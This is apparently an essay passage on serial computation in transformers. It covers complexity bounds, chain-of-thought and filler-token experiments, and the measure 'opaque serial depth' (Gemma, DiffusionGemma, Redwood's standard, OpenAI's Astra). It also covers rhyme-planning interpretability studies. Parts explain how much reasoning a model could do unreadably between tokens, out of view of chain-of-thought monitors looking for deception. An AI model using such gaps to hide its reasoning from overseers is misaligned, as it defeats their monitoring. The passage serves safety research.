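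The conditional claims still appear to be conditional, although AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals P as an open question. Since NC<sup>1</sup> lies inside P, this means that nobody had separated TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup> either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October. They include a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory, but none of the titles refers to a separation of these classes.

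In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon, while Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one in his lifetime. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the status of the card puzzle, because TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> both lie inside P.

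All of these results still assume that the classes differ. Most experts believe they do, but expert belief has recently proved a poor guide. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that researchers had studied the hypothesis because so many other hardness results followed from it. The claim that "transformers provably need chain of thought for serial problems" is therefore conditional on the classes being different.

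### Whether trained transformers show the difference

Li and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on four artificial tasks, using large amounts of generated data. In one condition the model wrote out the intermediate results, in another it answered directly, and in a third it received extra hints but wrote no chain of thought.

- **Modular addition** asks for the remainder of a sum. It is in TC<sup>0</sup>, and one layer was enough for the simplest version, telling odd from even.
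- **Permutation composition** is the card puzzle.
- **Iterated squaring** means squaring a number again and again and keeping only the remainder each time. Starting from 3 and dividing by 11, one gets 9, 4, 5 and so on.
- **The circuit value problem** asks for the output of a circuit described in the input.

On the last three tasks, models without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed altogether. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The theory predicts this pattern, including the exception for addition.

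The written steps may also have helped by making the tasks easier to learn. A model that learns from worked solutions sees the correct intermediate result after every instruction, while a model that learns only from final answers has to discover the method by itself. The condition with hints partly separates the two explanations. So does the contrast between addition and the other tasks, because if worked solutions were simply easier to learn from, shallow models should have had trouble with addition too.

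Evidence from large models trained on ordinary text is weaker. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4's performance fell as the dependency graph of a problem got deeper. One would expect this if serial steps were the bottleneck, but deeper problems also tend to be longer and rarer in the training data.

### Filler tokens and parallel attempts

Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, tests whether a model benefits from the serial steps or just from more computation. Since the dots are known in advance, the machine can process them all at once. A hundred dots add 300 cells to the three-layer grid, but the longest path through it still contains 3 layer computations. The dots lengthen the input but leave the depth constant, so a model with any polynomial number of them can still solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>.

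Extra cells can also help with problems that split into parts that can be solved in parallel. Suppose a model has to decide whether any three of twelve numbers add up to zero. It could use one dot for each of the 66 pairs and check, at all the dots in parallel, whether a third number brings the pair's sum to zero. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on a problem of this kind. With dots in place of a chain of thought, the models solved instances that they could not solve by answering immediately, although they learned to use the dots only with carefully designed training data.

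So an improvement from filler tokens shows that a model can do useful work that isn't readable in its output, but not that it has gained serial depth. In the card puzzle, the model could use the dots to store merged pairs of instructions, but it would still need another layer for the next round of merging.

Having the model sample the dots itself makes little difference. The graph then has the same arrows as it does for written reasoning, from the top of each column to the bottom of the next, and its longest path is just as long. But the model always picks a dot, so these arrows carry no information, and software could fill in the dots beforehand without changing anything.

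Running many attempts at once is another way to add computation without serial depth. A hundred 1,000-token chains of thought contain a hundred times as much computation as one, but the longest path is the same, and with enough chips they take about as long. This works well when someone can recognize a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 88%. It doesn't help much if every attempt is too short for the problem. A model that has lost track of five cards is guessing among 120 orders, and voting among guesses doesn't improve them.

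Some researchers generalize this into a "serial scaling hypothesis" that many important problems need long chains of dependent steps that no amount of parallel computation can replace. For the card puzzle and its relatives, the hypothesis depends on the unproved separations. It is an empirical question how many practical problems resemble the card puzzle. The merging trick is a reason for caution, because a problem that people solve in a thousand steps may need only ten rounds.

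### Extra layers or extra thought tokens

Written tokens lengthen the path across the text, and layers lengthen it within each pass. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang and colleagues also compared these two ways of lengthening the path. Their Latent Recurrent Transformer passes the final vector at each token directly to the next token's computation, so information can return from the top layer to the bottom without being reduced to a single sampled token. Unlike written tokens, their "thought tokens" are internal vectors that nobody can read. Each one adds one more pass through the same layers before the model predicts the next word.

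The table shows prediction errors in bits per byte, where lower is better, for two model sizes. Times are relative to a standard transformer with 16 or 20 layers.

| Latent Recurrent Transformer | 16 layers | 20 layers | Time per written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.798 | 0.762 | 1.1 |
| Twice as many layers | 0.780 | 0.741 | 2.2 |
| One thought token | 0.783 | 0.742 | 2.3 |
| Three times as many layers | 0.771 | 0.731 | 3.3 |
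| Two thought tokens | 0.776 | 0.736 | 3.4 |

Adding one thought token gave 83% of the gain from doubling the layers in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, with about 48% fewer parameters. Doubling the layers still worked slightly better, and in the smaller model its advantage grew from 0.003 to 0.006 as the training data increased eightfold.

The most informative result about serial depth came from cutting the connection between a thought token and the next word. The model still ran the same number of layers per word, but its longest uninterrupted path became shorter, and the error rose from 0.783 to 0.792. Huang and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to depth, because the connection also gives the next word a richer summary of what came before, which could help even if the number of steps didn't matter.

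The connection slows training, because the model now needs the final vector of each word in an existing text before it can process the next. Huang and colleagues get around this with a form of Jacobi iteration, which they stop after a few rounds, before convergence is guaranteed. Training therefore uses much shorter chains of dependent passes than text generation does.

Adding more thought tokens also stops helping at some point. A 16-layer model trained with up to two of them scored 0.776 with two, but got worse with three (0.782) and four (0.787). All these scores measure prediction of ordinary text, so we can't infer from them how well thought tokens would work on a puzzle that needs hundreds of dependent steps.

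### Whether the written steps are the ones used

Serial depth is a property of the graph, and a path may carry nothing relevant to the answer. A model can write twenty lines of working and reach its answer without using them. In Anthropic's experiment with 3² − 2, the model worked towards "seven" internally while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The written tokens had nothing to do with the calculation, though each added a full pass to the longest path.

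Li and colleagues mention another reason for doubt, which is that studies from 2022 found that chain-of-thought prompting still helps when the worked examples in the prompt contain incorrect reasoning. This suggests that the form of the text matters at least as much as its content. But a model can copy the format of a bad example while relying on correct steps of its own.

Changing the model's own working is a more direct test. In the card puzzle, someone could replace the third line, B E A C D, with E B A C D and let the model continue. If the model uses that line, moving the last card to the front gives D E B A C. If it ignores the line, it will still answer D B E A C. An answer of D E B A C is good evidence that the model took the order from the written line. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The instructions and earlier lines are still in the text, so the model may have detected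 the error and recomputed the order, even if it normally relies on what it wrote.

Further evidence comes from comparing the model's accuracy when it answers after written working, after an equal number of dots, and immediately. If it gets long card puzzles right with written working but does no better than one in 120 in the other two conditions, the information it needs must pass through the written tokens in some form, though not necessarily the form a reader would assume. If it does equally well in all three, as it probably would when asked who owns Beats Music, the answer did not depend on writing out the working, though the working may still be an accurate account of how the model found the answer.

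## Measuring how much serial computation happens between written tokens

In the earlier example of 500 tokens of reasoning, a 32-layer model performed 16,032 layer computations in a row before it answered, writing a token that people can read after every 32 of them. Developers rely on these tokens when they monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or unauthorized actions. The more steps a model can take between readable tokens, the more reasoning it could do unmonitored. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah call the length of this unreadable stretch *opaque serial depth*.

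### Counting gates instead of layers

Layers are the obvious unit for measuring serial computation, but what counts as a layer depends on who wrote the code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization step is a separate layer or part of an existing one, and whether attention should count as deeper than a simple linear operation. They avoid these questions by measuring the depth of a circuit that computes the same function as the network.

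In these circuits, each wire carries a number. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger one, or it can apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. Each gate adds only two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, and adding *n* numbers takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, rounded up.

To measure a model, one first marks the points in its computation that people can interpret, such as the input and output tokens. The definition is then

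$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\;\min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

Here *u* is a marked point, *C* is a circuit that computes *u* from the marked points before it, and *P* is a path through that circuit. Each marked point gets a number, the length of the longest path in its shallowest circuit, and the measure is the largest of these numbers. The circuit's size may grow only as a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow.

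Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own operations form such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

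| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

The total is 9, but the minimum depth is 1. Once the weights are fixed, this network computes a piecewise linear function of one number, and the rules allow any such function as a single gate. This shortcut isn't available for a language model, which combines thousands of numbers, but the example shows how far an upper bound can be from the minimum.

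### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of openly available models from Google. The table gives these bounds for the longest text each model accepts, about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
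| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Within this family, counting layers would have given the same ranking and similar ratios, but the finer count is more useful for seeing where the steps come from. In most layers of the 1B model, four rounds of normalization account for 68 of the 169 steps, so including or excluding them changes the count considerably.

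The length of the text hardly affects the bound, which is 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> *T* for the 1B model and a text of *T* tokens. Only four of the model's layers attend to the whole text, and each sums numbers across it twice, so doubling the text adds eight steps. The other 22 layers attend to at most the previous 512 tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 raises the bound from 4,450 to 4,490, less than one percent.

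The hand calculations take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways of merging operations.

They used the program to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had 28 layers instead of 48, and they evaluated it on only 512 tokens. Newer models show the opposite pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program and reported bounds of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the larger dense version. Some of that gap may come from how the code is written,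 which is a good reason not to rank designs by a single automatic bound.

### How the design changes the count

Differences between designs can be far larger than any of these. The table compares several designs, where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the number of values in each vector. The last column counts only layer-sized steps, for 32 layers and 500 tokens of reasoning.

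| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 32 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | about 532 |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | *L* × *T*(log *T* + log *D*) | 16,032 |
| Unreadable external memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | No limit |

An ordinary transformer also passes unreadable vectors from token to token, through the key-value cache, but each of these connections leads to a higher layer, so they barely lengthen the path of serial computation. In a recurrent network, the state moves from one token to the next within the same layer, so a path can include many of these steps before it reaches the top layer.

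In a *continuous latent chain of thought*, the model feeds its final vector straight back into the first layer as the next input, instead of sampling a token between reasoning steps. COCONUT, a model from Meta, works this way. It takes as many serial steps as a model that writes its reasoning, but if nobody can interpret the vectors, all 16,032 steps belong to one opaque path.

External memory can extend the path beyond a single answer. If a model stores vectors, retrieves them for a later question, processes them further and stores the result, the path grows with every question. The path ends at each note if the model keeps its notes in ordinary text.

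The formula for recurrent networks assumes that there is no shortcut through the sequence, but some designs have one. Mamba, a recurrent model, usually runs one token at a time, but a machine can also combine its updates in pairs, as with the chain that halves a number and adds 1. Its opaque serial depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's. The measure depends on the function a model computes, so the depth can be much smaller than the number of steps the model runs in sequence.

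### One diffusion model, two answers

A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and then revises them repeatedly. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from a Gemma 4 model, starts with a "canvas" of random tokens and improves the whole canvas at each step. It passes the current tokens, which people can read, to the next step. It also passes a vector for each position, which people can't read directly. This vector blends the embeddings (input vectors) of all the candidate tokens for that position.

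Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways for a text of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Corresponding Gemma 4 model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not interpretable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes 48 revision steps. The model normally stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the bound to about a third of that figure.

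To find out which answer fits better, Engels and colleagues restricted what the vectors could carry. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not lower the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. With the 3% cut-off, most of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one, which suggests that the vectors mainly hold guesses about the wording.

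This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model on these tasks. The result depends on building the vectors from token embeddings, which pushes them towards readable content. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of training that rewards only correct results, could produce much more opaque vectors.

A model's intermediate states can also be readable without showing the reasoning that connects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". The drafts show that the answer changed but not why.

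### Redwood's standard for an interpretable point

The choice of interpretable points can change the result by a factor of more than 25. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), who worked at the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, propose a rule for choosing them in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

Sheffield and colleagues call a point "natural-language-rooted", and count it as an interpretable bottleneck, if the model first learned what to produce there from training on human-understandable material, such as text or code. A point fails if developers added outputs whose meanings come from somewhere else, if they modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, or if training adjusts what passes through the point as if it were an ordinary internal vector. *NLS depth* is the longest path between natural-language-rooted points.

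The standard's main advantage is that one can apply it before training a model, using only the model's design and training plan. Its drawback is that the result depends on where the tokens came from, not on whether anyone can understand them. If a model's written reasoning degenerates into gibberish during ordinary training, its NLS depth stays the same. If developers give a model new symbols to think with, each symbol lengthens the opaque path, even if researchers later learn to read it. DiffusionGemma also gets the high figure, despite the evidence from Engels and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues regard that kind of evidence as worthwhile but expect it to become less reliable as models grow.

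They also use different gates. One of theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can replace several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490, at the same maximum text length. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without the rules used to count it.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they give a rough formula, in which each logarithm is rounded up:

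$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17\bigr)$$

With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 2,624. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the vector length adds only 128 and doubling the number of tokens adds 32. NLS depth therefore closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

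None of the open-weight models that Sheffield and colleagues examined had an NLS depth above 17,000. In these models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that continues and training budgets keep growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to increase by about 22% a year, doubling in three to four years.

Two models depart from the trend. Kimi-K3 uses a form of recurrence that adds depth, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets most of its depth from a small normalization procedure that runs twice in each of 61 layers and takes 100 steps each time, or 12,200 in all. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition.

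*Full-bandwidth transformers* would far exceed these figures. They write ordinary tokens but also carry internal vectors from one pass into the next. Their tokens may still meet Redwood's standard, but that doesn't limit the depth, because information can bypass the tokens through the vectors. If one pass has a depth of 2,624, a thousand tokens would give a depth of about 2.6 million. The depth of Huang and colleagues' Latent Recurrent Transformer would also grow with the number of tokens it writes, because it passes its final vector to the next token's computation.

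### What OpenAI has said about Astra

No one outside the leading companies can do this calculation for their unreleased designs. For the closest thing to a published number, Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Pachocki made the statement in a post on X at the start of September 2026 to correct what he called confused reporting. The Information had just reported that Astra used a looped design, and as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, several safety researchers were alarmed. A LessWrong post from the same week, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, reproduces the passage about depth and some of the replies.

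Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" set low for now, where OpenAI might be able to raise the number of loops later with little extra training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Geoffrey Irving made a more basic objection to arguments of this kind. He said experts on circuit complexity think a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much, and a limit in the hundreds is a "fake bound".

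The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka noted that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. This is right when the number of loops is fixed, because one can then unroll them into an ordinary stack of layers.

Pachocki's statement gives a ratio to GPT-4, but not an absolute number, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design. He also didn't specify how he counted, or whether he meant the computation for one token or for a whole answer. The latter distinction makes a large difference in some looped designs. If the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop stored at the previous token, a path can run through all the loops at one token and then through all of them again at the next. As Sheffield and colleagues explain, depth then grows with the number of tokens, however few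 loops each token gets. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way.

Even a factor of two may matter. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate open-weight models have been getting deeper, an increase that large would take years. The LessWrong post also cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long. The post's author has little confidence in the exact number, though, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

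In a follow-up essay a few days later, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, for three reasons. Reasoning is now mixed with communication that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter without written reasoning. Pachocki attributes the last to better pretraining and does not mention depth. If he is right, a model can do more between tokens even when its depth stays the same. Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish their policies on such designs, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure.

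### A length that does not depend on the clock

For a mechanist, opaque serial depth adds a length to the dependency order. The grid of layers and tokens shows which steps depend on others, and opaque serial depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps. This is more than the bare order that van Gelder and Port complained about, since one can now say that one path is three times as long as another. It still isn't a rate or a duration, because running the chip at half speed doubles the time a pass takes but leaves its depth unchanged.

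The definition of a serial operation is partly a convention. The LessWrong post cites an estimate by Fabien Roger that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 for a model of GPT-3's size, with 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and 2,048 tokens. Roger proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations happen between readable words. GPT-3 could make 250 passes between readable words within that limit by his count, but only about 12 by Redwood's. Ratios between models are safer to use, provided both models' operations are counted the same way.

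The counted steps also may not be stages of a mechanism. The shallowest circuit, like the parallel solvers, can reach the right output through steps the network never performs. When Mamba runs one token at a time, for example, an explanation of that run should include every update, even though the shallow circuit merges them.

An upper bound also supports conclusions in only one direction. If a task needs more serial steps than a model's bound allows, a model that succeeds must have passed some intermediate result through a readable point. Applying this requires knowing how many steps the task needs, and nobody knows that for most tasks. Proofs that a problem requires great depth mostly rest on unproved assumptions, as with the card puzzle, and no one has a comparable result for planning a deception.

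A high bound shows only that the architecture allows many serial steps. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B contributed to the output largely independently of one another, but the bound counts all of them. The claim about Apple involves three steps, and even the smallest Gemma 3 model allows thousands. A model's depth therefore can't show whether it first identifies the subject and then retrieves the fact. Testing this requires interventions such as blocking attention while the model runs.

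## Deciding whether an answer is one run or many

Suppose a model answers a question in 200 tokens, including the end-of-text token. We can describe this as 200 runs of the same mechanism, each ending with a probability distribution over the next token, or as a single run that begins with the question, goes through the same layers 200 times and ends with the end-of-text token. The computation is the same either way. But a claim about what the model does first and last can be true under one description and false under the other, so anyone who makes such a claim has to choose between them.

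### What the mechanists' criteria decide

Machamer and colleagues distinguish mechanisms by their entities and activities, their start and finish conditions, and their functional roles. The table applies these criteria to both descriptions.

| Criterion | One forward pass | The whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | The layers, their weights and the results stored from earlier tokens | The same, plus the software that picks each token and feeds it back |
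| Start | The text so far | The question |
| Finish | A probability distribution | The end-of-text token, or a limit on length |
| Functional role | Predicting one token | Answering the question |

The columns differ in every row, so these are two mechanisms, and the criteria give no reason to call either of them the real one. We don't need to choose between them, because one mechanism can be part of another. The opening of a sodium channel is a component of the mechanism of depolarization, which is a component of the mechanism by which one nerve cell signals to another. In the same way, a forward pass can be a component of the mechanism that produces an answer. It is a mistake to take the start from one column and the finish from the other, as in "First identifies the subject, then retrieves the fact, then writes the answer," which begins inside a pass and ends outside it.

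Repeating the layers doesn't rule out treating the answer as one run, because mechanists allow the same part to act at several stages of one mechanism. The endpoint is harder to choose. A whole answer is a product that investigators may want to understand, but whether it also completes a single process depends on how closely the passes are connected.

### Protein synthesis as a test case

Cells also make proteins by repeating one cycle many times. A ribosome, which assembles the protein, begins at a start codon, a group of three bases on the messenger RNA. It then goes through one cycle for each amino acid it adds. A transfer RNA whose bases match the next codon brings an amino acid, the ribosome bonds it to the growing chain, and the messenger RNA moves along by one codon. No transfer RNA normally matches a stop codon. When the ribosome reaches one, a protein called a release factor binds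 there instead, and the finished chain comes free.

A ribosome takes about 300 cycles to make a protein of 300 amino acids, but biologists describe the synthesis as one process with a beginning, a long middle and an end. Repeating a cycle therefore does not by itself split a process into many runs. Text generation closely resembles protein synthesis. In both, each cycle uses the same apparatus and adds one unit from a fixed set, and the stop signal belongs to the same code as everything else. Machamer and colleagues call the ribosome a "non-specific site" because the messenger RNA determines which protein it makes. A model's weights are similarly non-specific, since they stay the same whatever the prompt.

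Protein synthesis and text generation also differ in other ways. The messenger RNA contains the whole sequence before the ribosome starts, while generated text has no such template. If a transfer RNA brings the wrong amino acid, the ribosome adds it and reads the next codon as usual, so the rest of the sequence is normally unaffected. (A few growing chains do affect the process by stalling the ribosome making them.) In generated text, a wrong token can change every token after it, because the model computes each one from all the tokens before it. The stop codon is also in place from the start, whereas the end of an answer doesn't exist until the model produces it.

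The ribosome also holds on to the unfinished chain. If the two separate halfway, a second ribosome can't finish the protein from a list of the amino acids added so far. But a second computer with the same weights can finish a half-written answer from the text alone.

A language model's passes depend on one another's products more than the ribosome's cycles do, which favours treating the answer as one run. But the passes are also much easier to separate, and that is a reason to count each one as its own run. The comparison with protein synthesis therefore can't settle whether an answer is one run or many, so we have to look at what carries over from one token to the next.

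### Why both sides claim the cache

When a model writes a new token, it reads the keys and values stored from earlier tokens. This looks like good evidence for a single run, because internal results from one pass go into the next without first becoming text. But another machine can also rebuild the whole cache from the text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the output of the pass at position *i* in two ways that show why. With the weights held fixed, they amount to

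$$\hat{y}_i = G_i(x_1,\dots,x_i) = \tilde{G}_i(h_1,\dots,h_{i-1},\,x_i)$$

Here *x* stands for the tokens and *h* for the internal vectors at each position. The left-hand version takes only the tokens as inputs, while the right-hand version also takes the earlier vectors. Both are correct, because *h*<sub>1</sub> depends only on *x*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> depends only on *h*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Software may have picked some of the tokens at random, but its picks are in the text.

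Someone who thinks each token is a separate run can point to the left-hand version. On this view, the cache only saves time. The machine could rebuild everything in a 40-gibibyte cache for 128,000 tokens from the tokens themselves, which take up about 272 kilobytes at 17 bits each. Someone who thinks the answer is one run can point to the right-hand version, which describes what the machine did. The pass at token 50 read stored vectors, and changing those vectors would have changed its output even if the text had stayed the same.

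Recomputability is weaker evidence for separate runs than it seems. A machine can also recompute the vector after layer 14 from the text and the weights, but nobody concludes that layers 1 to 14 are one run and layer 15 another. The starting conditions of any deterministic process are enough to reconstruct its intermediate states, so if recomputability made stages separate runs, no deterministic mechanism would have more than one stage.

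The fact that internal results are passed from one token to the next doesn't settle the question either. A run's set-up can come from earlier processes, as a trained network's weights do, so the stored keys and values can be part of the set-up for a new run. After any token, the text so far has the same form as a prompt, so a machine can start there from the text alone, whereas it can't start at layer 15 without layer 14's result. This is a practical reason to divide the process between tokens, but it doesn't make that division necessary.

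The model wrote its tokens one after another, but a second machine can also rebuild the cache by processing the finished text all at once, with far fewer sequential steps. The resulting caches are the same apart from rounding, so the difference in their histories doesn't matter for explaining the next token. However, an explanation of how the model arrived at the text has to account for the original sequence of steps.

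### Preparing for later tokens

The passes would be more closely connected if some of them did work for the benefit of later ones. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways an early pass can help a later one. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token but useful later. With *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this also turns out to be useful later.

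Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching, because an error at token 20 also adjusts the computation the model did at tokens 1 to 19. Wu and colleagues removed this influence and called the result *myopic* training. They first tried it on an artificial task where preparation helps. A small network reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines.

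In the version where the sum appeared at only 1% of positions, each sine had a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained network still computed the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later positions even when the work will probably be wasted.

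On ordinary English, preparation mattered far less. A normally trained GPT-2 had a prediction error of 3.28, a myopic version had 3.40, and a version that could not read earlier positions had 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the normal model at the start of a text, where there was little earlier work to draw on, and fell behind later. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, though pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

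These models are small by current standards, and Wu and colleagues trained them on sequences of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for long preparations. But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a compatible result for Gemma 2. Features that training had shaped for later positions contributed less to predicting up to five tokens ahead than features that directly help predict the next token. Both findings are averages over ordinary text, in which most tokens may need no preparation, so they don't rule out preparation in special cases.

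### Rhymes

A rhyming couplet is one such case, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. In the rabbit couplet mentioned earlier, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they also affected the words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison with "like" and wrote a line that led to "habit".

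They then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a planned word at that point made the line end with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the others, or the method may have missed the features.

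Later work on open models has confirmed parts of this and qualified others. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading a future token from a model's vectors does not prove that the model plans. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, its later tokens are predictable without any planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes the later word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it to lead up to it (backward planning).

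Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest Qwen3 models always produced "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" reliably. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the planned noun affects the article before it. But they found little backward planning in couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time, but the second line written after this change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original second line did.

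In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, changing the vector at a single position near the end of the first line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing". When they steered it towards a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines out of their poems, removed the last word and asked the model to fill it in. Every model supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading up to it. They describe implicit planning as universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

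Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that it matters a good deal which position researchers change. In Gemma-3-27B, they replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. At the best layer, this made the model use the other rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads, which copy information from the rhyming word to the line break, accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement did almost nothing. These models kept using information from the rhyming word itself, even though Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break.

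This may explain much of the disagreement. If someone changes the vector at "wing" so that it resembles a word ending in "-ight", the model may simply have a different word to rhyme with, and it would then write a different line whether or not it had planned one. A change at the line break is better evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must come from work the model did earlier. Only one of the models that Ma and Rui tested uses rhyme information at the line break.

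Other studies suggest that the amount of planning also varies by task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B solved the rhyming task by improvising but switched between planning and improvising on programming problems, sometimes from one token to the next. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models looked only a few tokens ahead when writing strings that follow a simple grammar, but further when finding a path through a network.

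So some models compute something at one token that they use several tokens later, and an explanation of the second line about the rabbit has to begin at the line break. The answer can still be divided, though, because the "rabbit" features depend only on the text up to the line break. A second machine that takes over in the middle of the second line will compute the same features at the line break and can continue towards the same word.

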